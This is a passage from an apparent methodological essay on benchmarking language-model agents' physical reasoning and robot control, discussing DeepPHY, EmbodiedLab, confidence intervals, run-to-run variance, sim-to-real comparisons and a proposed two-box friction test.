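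They kept the puzzle and commands the same and gave OpenAI's o1 three kinds of observation, with ten trials each.

| What o1 received | Final success | Steps to reach 80% success | Average share of results misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 80% | 11 | 22% |
| Colour and depth images | 80% | Between 11 and 15 | 27% |
| The true state as text | 80% | 15 | 5% |

o1 was slowest with perfect information, even though it misread far fewer results. Zenkri and Brock suspected that its mistakes about what it saw were helping it. The final success rates don't show this difference between kinds of observation. A strategy modelled on how people solve such puzzles reached 80% success in nine steps and eventually succeeded in every trial.

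Ten trials per condition are too few to establish this, so they tested it in simulation. GPT-4o received the state as text, but with a set probability the text gave the opposite of its last action's actual result. They ran 30 trials at each of seven error rates from 0% to 60%. With accurate reports, GPT-4o opened the lockbox in 23% of trials. With 40% of the reports false, it succeeded in roughly two-thirds of trials, about 2.85 times as often. The success rate fell at error rates above 40%.

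Loops in the action logs may explain this. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever the same series of three or more actions appeared at least twice in a trial. With accurate reports, about 80% of trials contained a loop. At the 40% error rate, loops were about a quarter less common. Success also tended to be lower where loops were more common, with a correlation of −0.69. When a part doesn't move, an accurate report shows the model the same state as before, and the model tends to repeat its choice, but a false report can interrupt the repetition.

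A report that is wrong half the time carries no information, and one that is wrong 40% of the time carries almost none. GPT-4o did best when it could learn very little from each report, so its higher score is not evidence of better reasoning.

The explanation based on loops is less certain. A trial ends when the lockbox opens, so successful trials are shorter and have less time for loops to appear. A more direct test would keep the reports accurate but stop the agent from repeating a series of actions. Zenkri and Brock didn't report results for a random agent. If a random agent opened the lockbox in two-thirds of trials, the false reports may have helped simply by making GPT-4o act more randomly.

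The paper acknowledges that both models are old, that it used only one lockbox layout, and that the simulation shows a plausible mechanism but does not explain the robot results. The method is still useful because it found a difference that three identical success rates did not show.

### DeepPHY: describing and controlling

*DeepPHY*, from Xu and colleagues, includes a random agent and tests 17 models from 2025 and earlier in six interactive physics environments. The table gives success rates when the models chose actions without first writing a prediction.

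| Environment | What the agent does | Dimensions | Random agent | Best model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | Places a ball to make other balls touch | 2D | 8% | 23% | – |
| I-PHYRE | Removes blocks at chosen times so that balls fall into a pit | 2D | 63% | 82% | – |
| Kinetix | Runs motors and thrusters to bring shapes together | 2D | 21% | 27% | – |
| Pooltool | Chooses the speed and spin of billiard shots | 3D, shown from above | 48% | 75% | 100% |
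| Angry Birds | Launches birds at structures | 2D | 18% | 41% | 65% |
| Cut the Rope | Cuts ropes and uses props to deliver a sweet | 2D | 11% | 26% | 41% |

Of DeepPHY's environments, only Pooltool simulates three dimensions, and its agents see a flat picture. DeepPHY therefore tests physical prediction and timing, but not the ability to navigate a room.

The I-PHYRE scores look much less impressive when compared with a random agent's. Within ten attempts, GPT-4o solved 53% of the puzzles, while the random agent solved 63%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, beat the random agent on the first attempt, with 36% against 21%, but nine more attempts raised its score only to 38%. GPT-4o may also have done worse than the random agent partly because it stuck with failed plans.

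In PHYRE, the score of the best model, o3, rose about eightfold, from 2.9% on the first attempt to 23.1% after ten. The random agent's score rose nearly sevenfold, from 1.1% to 7.6%. A good part of o3's improvement could therefore have come from more tries, which fits Xu and colleagues' view that models learn little from failed attempts. The action menu may also lower every score, because it offers only 25 positions and five ball sizes. Trying all 125 combinations on each puzzle would show how many puzzles can be solved with this menu.

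The Pooltool table entry leaves out GPT-4o-mini's score of 100%. That model chose medium speed and top spin for every shot, and the target ball went in on the eighth shot in every game. The software aimed each shot automatically and the environment had no randomness, so the same choices produced in effect the same game all 100 times.

Xu and colleagues conclude that models can describe physical events better than they can control them. They tested this by asking the models to predict what each action would do before taking it. In one Kinetix episode, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly predicted the effect of its first move, but then repeated the command without allowing for the speed it had gained and hit an obstacle. Asking for predictions lowered o3's I-PHYRE score from 82% to 77% and Claude Opus 4's from 72% to 51%.

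But the effect wasn't consistent. Predictions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's I-PHYRE score from 58% to 68%, and Claude Sonnet 4's PHYRE score from 2% to 13%. DeepPHY doesn't score the predictions, and some of the correct ones are vague. For example, a prediction that a robot arm will move closer to an object would fit many different commands. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the models control actions poorly than that they predict well. A stricter test would compare a model's prediction of where the ball will stop with the simulator's result.

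Errors in reading the image may also explain some of the failures. Xu and colleagues label the props in Cut the Rope so that the models don't have to locate them, and attribute most failures there to timing or the order of actions. But when they asked two models about the ropes in one level, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted three instead of four, and o3 counted correctly but connected the ropes to the wrong points, even after a hint. Without correct information about what a rope is holding up, a model can't predict what cutting it will do. Testing the models again with a text list of each rope's two ends would show how many of the failures came from misreading the image.

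### What 13 passes in 60 can tell us

Even with good controls, a difference between two scores may be chance. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a success rate $\hat p$ on $n$ tasks, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

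A 95% confidence interval for the pass rate treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger set of similar ones. Fable's 13 passes in 60 give an interval of about 13% to 34%, and Sol's 9 in 60 give about 8% to 26%. The intervals for a single ability are much wider because they rest on fewer tasks. Fable passed none of the seven physical reasoning tasks, which is compatible with a true pass rate as high as 35%. Sol passed one of the seven, which gives an interval of 3% to 51%.

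Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, because both models attempted the same tasks. Comparing them task by task removes much of the variation caused by differences in task difficulty. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites later work in which pairing made a comparison several times more powerful.

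Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model passes 13 of 60 tasks with images and 5 without, and that all 5 are among the 13. Eight tasks were then passed only with images, and none were passed only without them. If images made no difference, each of these eight would be equally likely to go either way, and all eight would go the same way only 0.8% of the time. This is strong evidence that the images helped, even though the 95% confidence intervals for the two pass rates (13% to 34% and 4% to 18%) overlap.

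Comparing Fable and Sol task by task doesn't show that either is better. WorldLeague's published counts imply that Fable passed seven or eight tasks that Sol failed, while Sol passed three or four that Fable failed. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time. With 13 systems there are 78 possible pairs, so some pairs will probably look different by chance. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this by taking every comparison into account.

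### When the total stays still and the tasks don't

Zhou and colleagues ran Sol through WorldLeague a second time with a different seed. Its scores changed on 11 of the 60 tasks, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so its average fell only from 22.28 to 21.44.

| Sol's average score | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 14.0 | 17.3 |
| Grounding | 19.6 | 25.5 |
| Geometry | 18.6 | 13.7 |
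| Physical reasoning | 14.3 | 0 |
| Memory | 27.1 | 41.7 |
| Constraints | 50.0 | 33.3 |

The physical reasoning score fell to zero because Sol failed to build the stable tower, which it had built before. Counting extra runs for other experiments, Sol attempted that tower four times with ordinary motion commands and succeeded once. Three of the attempts, including the success, used the same seed, though their conditions differed slightly.

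Software benchmarks show the same pattern. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding model five times. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail across two equivalent runs at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on coding tasks and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6 percentage points.

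This variation makes it risky to draw conclusions from one run with a control and one without. Zhou and colleagues gave Sol ready-made grasping and placing skills on three tasks. With these skills, Sol failed a task it had completed using motion commands alone, and it scored zero on the other two tasks with or without them. On a different task, Sol succeeded with full feedback on its movements and ran out of decisions without it. Each version had only one episode, so either difference in results could be ordinary variation. The log is more informative about the skills, because it shows that Sol chose an object that was out of reach in 30 of its 52 attempts to use the grasping skill, so it often hadn't moved the robot close enough.

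Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and using two extra measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Suppose one agent always passes the same half of the tasks, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both average 50%, but with three attempts, the first scores 50% on both measures, while the second scores 87.5% on pass@3 and 12.5% on pass^3. The second agent's successes are more likely to involve luck.

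### Ten episodes are not ten tasks

Running more episodes of the same task gives a better estimate of how reliably an agent does that task, but little information about how it would do on others. In AA-Robotics-Sim, from Artificial Analysis, the top model passed 61 of its 100 scored episodes, which covered only ten tasks. If these were 100 independent tasks, the Wilson interval for its pass rate would be 51% to 70%. But the model passed all ten episodes in each of four tasks, so results within a task are clearly correlated.

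If $n$ episodes come in groups of $m$ per task, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent tasks. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the model's 100 episodes are worth about 18 tasks, and the interval widens to roughly 39% to 80%. When the correlation is unknown, testers can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random, with all their episodes, and recalculating the score each time.

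A tester who can run 120 episodes could test 12 tasks ten times each or 60 tasks twice each. With the same correlation of 0.5 between runs of a task, the 12 tasks give as much information as 22 independent episodes, and the 60 tasks as much as 80. Running each task twice also reveals many of the results that change from one run to the next.

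## Testing whether the ability carries over

Repeated runs can show that an agent reliably gets the key from behind one box, but not that it could do so with another box or on another floor. An agent that predicts sliding and tipping can get the key, but so can one that has only learned to push at 0.4 m. If each succeeds nine times in ten, a success doesn't help tell them apart. If the first agent still succeeded 85% of the time on a new floor and the second only 10% (both numbers are invented), a success there would be 8.5 times as likely to come from the first.

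Benchmark builders can make three kinds of change, each usually harder on the agent than the one before.

| What changes | What a pass makes less likely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The layout | The agent memorised positions or a series of movements | It may rely on a rule that fits only this friction or mass |
| The physics, with the layout fixed | The agent relies on such a rule | It may depend on clean images and exact movements |
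| The robot, from simulated to real | The agent exploits features of the simulator | It may correct mistakes without predicting anything |

### New layouts, same physics

Testing an agent in new rooms after practice, as AA-Robotics-Sim does, is the easiest of the three. It works best if the practice rooms and test rooms come from the same generator, so that the test rooms are new but no harder.

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether skills carry over to new layouts in Interphyre, a set of 2D puzzles based on PHYRE. An agent experiments on one set of layouts, and a second model turns the records into a list of skills and common mistakes. The agent then uses this list, without further updates, on layouts it hasn't seen. On the two hardest levels, models almost never succeeded without this experience. With it, GPT-6 Astra solved 100% and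 76% of the puzzles, respectively, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 83% and 96%.

These scores don't show that the agents could predict the results of their actions. The agents could still run simulations during the test, and a successful simulation ended the episode, so they could pass by trying settings until one worked. One saved skill, for a catapult puzzle, is to start with a drop height of −0.5 and adjust from there, since each change of 0.25 moves the landing point by 1.5 to 2 units. This helps when the target moves, but the numbers would probably be wrong under different gravity.

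Skills from easier levels also raised success on the catapult from 11% to 44%, although the agent had collected no experience on the catapult. This is better evidence that something general carried over, but the physics was the same as in the easier levels.

### Same layout, different physics

The pushed box works well for a matched pair, two rooms that differ only in the property under test. If the box has a half-width of 0.2 m and a friction coefficient of 0.4, it slides when pushed below a height of 0.5 m. Doubling the friction coefficient to 0.8 lowers that limit to 0.25 m under the slide-or-tip rule.

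| Push height | Friction 0.4 | Friction 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | Slides | Slides |
| 0.4 m | Slides | Tips onto the key |
| 0.6 m | Tips onto the key | Tips onto the key |

An agent that has learned to push at 0.4 m gets the key in the first room and buries it in the second. An agent that understands the problem should look at the second room's floor or test it, then push lower. It can test the floor by pushing gently near the bottom of the box, which is safe in both rooms. A 10 kg box starts to move at about 39 newtons in the first room and 78 in the second.

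An agent that always pushes low would still pass in both rooms. To prevent this, the builder can fix the push height at 0.4 m and put two identical boxes in the room, each with a copy of the key behind it. One box stands on a strip with friction 0.4 and the other on a strip with friction 0.8. The agent may test both boxes gently, but gets only one full push. The strips are swapped in the matching room. An agent that always chooses the left box passes in one room and fails in the other, so the builder should count a pair as passed only if the agent succeeds in both. An agent that guesses would pass a pair a quarter of the time, and five pairs in a row about 0.1% of the time.

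The strips shouldn't always look different, or the agent could learn that shiny means slippery. In some pairs the strips can look the same, and in others the shiny strip can have higher friction.

In *CALIPER* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026), a vision model sees two strikes on an object of unknown mass and friction, then predicts how far a third strike will send it. Seeing the first two strikes greatly improved the predictions. Replacing them with strikes on a different object, as a control, removed the improvement, so the predictions did depend on the original strikes. But with a fixed camera and a plain scene, even a network with random, untrained weights did almost as well as possible, because it could read the distances straight from the pixels. A builder could similarly swap the records of the agent's test pushes on the two boxes. An agent that uses the records should then choose the wrong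 box.

### What studies have changed so far

Few studies change mass, friction or gravity for a language-model agent and keep everything else the same. *PACE-Bench* (Zhan, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, though it is in 2D. A model writes a program that builds and controls a structure or machine, such as a vehicle that has to cross rough ground. The model starts with a design that works in one environment but fails in a second. The goal and commands are the same in both, but between two and ten physical settings differ on average. The model gets a list of settings that might have changed and has 20 attempts, each followed by a report of what failed and by how much. The benchmark has 144 of these environment pairs.

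The best system using Qwen3-14B, a small open model, solved 36% of the pairs in at least one of two runs. On 24 pairs about structures that have to stay standing, GPT-5.5 solved 67% and Qwen3-14B solved 38%. GPT-5.5 could therefore often repair a design after a hidden change, but it had up to 20 attempts per run, so it didn't have to predict the effect of each repair.

Zhan and colleagues also told some models exactly what had changed. Without extra methods, Qwen3-14B's success rate fell from 17% to 10% when it had this information, and the best result with the information was slightly below the best without it. They conclude that redesigning a machine is harder than working out what changed. That is plausible, but the test covered only three small models and about 48 pairs, so a seven-point difference amounts to three or four pairs. Stronger models might also make better use of the information.

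The changed environments were also harder. Models designing from scratch succeeded in 32% of the original environments but only 6% to 13% of the changed ones, so some failures may come from the added difficulty rather than from reusing the old design. The two-box rooms avoid this ambiguity because swapping the strips makes neither room harder.

*SIMPACT* (2025), in which a multimodal model plans by simulating possible actions, includes a task much like the pushed box, in which an object must be moved without toppling. The researchers varied the friction value to see how a bad estimate by the model would affect the result. At very high values nothing moved, and at very low values the object didn't topple at any height. This doesn't test whether the model notices a new floor. The model's own friction estimates stayed between 0.3 and 0.5. That consistency is useful on an ordinary table, but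 it would be a problem on a rubber mat if the estimates stayed the same there.

*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) changes the hidden physics of a simulated 3D laboratory in every episode. The agent controls a robot arm and has to measure a property, such as the stiffness of a spring, or build an object, such as a strong bridge. It can't rely on a remembered answer, because even the best fixed answer to a measuring task would be close enough in only 4% of cases on average. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 41% of the 35 tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 36% and GPT-6.1 Sol on 26%.

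Gao and colleagues then took over parts of the work on five of the tasks. Judging by the percentages, each figure for these tasks is based on about ten runs.

| What the agent still had to do | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Carry out a given method and read the instruments | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Choose the method and read the instruments | 90% | 80% | 70% |
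| Only read the instruments | 80% | 70% | 40% |

The models did no better when they were told the method, but they did much better when every operation was carried out for them. On a larger set of tasks, the same models calculated the right answer at least 96% of the time when they received the readings as text. They evidently know the textbook physics and can choose a suitable experiment, but knowing the formula for a spring is a narrower ability than predicting what an object will do when a gripper touches it.

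The building tasks test adaptation better because the apparatus differs from the textbook version in hidden ways. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 30% of these tasks, and the next two models on 10% each. In 80% of runs across all the models, the agent measured at most one design and so never compared alternatives, often because it had failed to assemble the first.

### Evidence from robot policies and videos

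*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) tested six vision-language-action models on lighter and heavier versions of the same objects. A milk carton went from 32 g to 309 g, and the instruction called it a "full carton of milk". In other tasks, visible coffee or soup made a mug or bowl 8 to 25 times as heavy. Each model attempted each version of each task 20 times.

With the heavier mugs and bowls, success fell from 93% to 74% for the policy π0-FAST and from 90% to 77% for π0.5. To see whether the policies adapted, Xu compared the first ten movement commands after each grasp. Most of the policies' commands differed no more between light and heavy objects than between repeated runs with the same object. People lift heavy things more slowly, but two policies lifted the full containers faster. A third slowed down for the full carton but also for an "empty" one, so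 it was reacting to the new wording.

Little in their training would have taught these policies otherwise, since the simulator gives every object the same low density. For some of them, Xu counted only commands planned before the lift, so the result shows that they didn't anticipate the weight but leaves open whether they could respond to it. No version had visible coffee without the extra mass, so the unfamiliar picture may explain part of the fall in success.

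*InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, 2026) tests language models with videos in which gravity, friction or bounciness may be altered. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37% overall with the question alone, 56% with the video, and 44% with the video's frames out of order, so it used the motion. But when asked what was unusual about an altered scene, Qwen3.8-27B most often answered as if the physics were normal. The frames had no timestamps, which makes weak gravity hard to distinguish from slow motion. The models also could only watch, and an agent that could drop something itself might do better.

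### From simulation to a real robot

Testing on a real robot introduces worn grippers, imperfect cameras and objects that nobody has measured, and there is no program with access to the true state of the room. These changes come all at once, so a failure is hard to explain. An agent may also pass without adapting to new physics, because a real floor may be much like the simulated one.

Artificial Analysis has tested language models on both physical and simulated robots. For AA-Robotics v0.1, a research preview from October 2026, it had models control physical robot arms in its laboratory. AA-Robotics-Sim followed a month later and uses a simulated humanoid. Because the robots differ, a gap between a model's scores on the two tests wouldn't isolate the effect of simulation.

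In *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), the same model and harness controlled a simulated robot and a real robot dog. The dog completed every test that required a decision about something it could see, but only half of the tests with several stages and neither of the two counting tests. The camera could pass through a doorway before the dog's body did, and the model received no confirmation that the dog had moved as commanded. The researchers chose the 31 real episodes by hand and stopped four of them early, so they do not treat the overall success rate as a measure of performance.

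Comparisons on matched tasks are easier to find for robot policies. NVIDIA reports that policies rank similarly in its simulated RoboLab benchmark and in RoboArena, which compares them on real robots. This isn't independent evidence, since NVIDIA makes RoboLab. Rankings can also match when success rates differ, as they would if three policies succeeded 80%, 60% and 40% of the time in simulation but 30%, 20% and 10% of the time on real robots. An independent study of language-model agents would need to report both simulated and real-world success rates on the same tasks.

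Recent results on real robots are strong on some tasks and weak on others. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a real-robot benchmark, and that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model use.

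Playground, which ranks robot-control systems, also finds that the best system's odds of outscoring an older policy rose more than ninefold in three months. It calculates that the best system would finish nine in ten of those hardest tasks within a year at this pace, or about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. The faster forecast depends heavily on two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which together raised the odds about fivefold in eight days.

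### Physical knowledge or quick correction?

These gains may mean that general models have learned a good deal about the physical world and can now use that knowledge to control a robot. EmbodiedLab supports this reading, since models did well once something else handled the objects. Playground's figures fit it too. Coding skill predicts most models' robot scores quite well, but GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of success are about nine times what its coding scores would suggest. Playground suggests that developers trained the newest models specifically on robots. That training could have taught them physics or just better ways to operate an arm.

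The other interpretation is that camera feedback, code and repeated attempts make up for poor physical prediction. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that Astra's widely shared robot painting of the Golden Gate Bridge took five iterations. The block and the puzzle piece also fit this interpretation. A camera can show that a hand is to the left of a bowl, but it shows much less about why a piece is jammed in a slot.

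Toropov tested two ways for Astra to control a real two-armed robot. A control program that Astra wrote in advance put the right object in the right container in 6 of 20 scenes. When Astra chose the movements itself from camera images, it succeeded in 18. Toropov found that most of the program's errors came from cases nobody had planned for, such as oddly shaped clamps. Astra's general knowledge was the same in both versions, so the improvement probably came mostly from being able to look and adjust. Astra still had to know how to respond to what it saw, so the result doesn't rule out the first reading.

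The two-box test could distinguish between the interpretations, and it would be cheap to run on a real robot with a smooth board and a rubber mat.

| Version of the test | If the agent predicts the physics | If it relies on correction |
|---|---|---|
| One full push, after gentle tests | It usually chooses the right box | It chooses the right box about half the time |
| Several full pushes, with the room reset after each | It usually succeeds on the first | It succeeds after one or more failures |
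| The records of the gentle tests swapped | It switches to the other box | Its choice doesn't follow the records |

The first version matters most because the agent can't recover from a bad choice. The agent should be allowed to write code, since a program can use physical knowledge by working out the friction from the test pushes and applying the slide-or-tip rule. Pushing one box and trying the other if the first falls over doesn't use that knowledge, even when a program does it.
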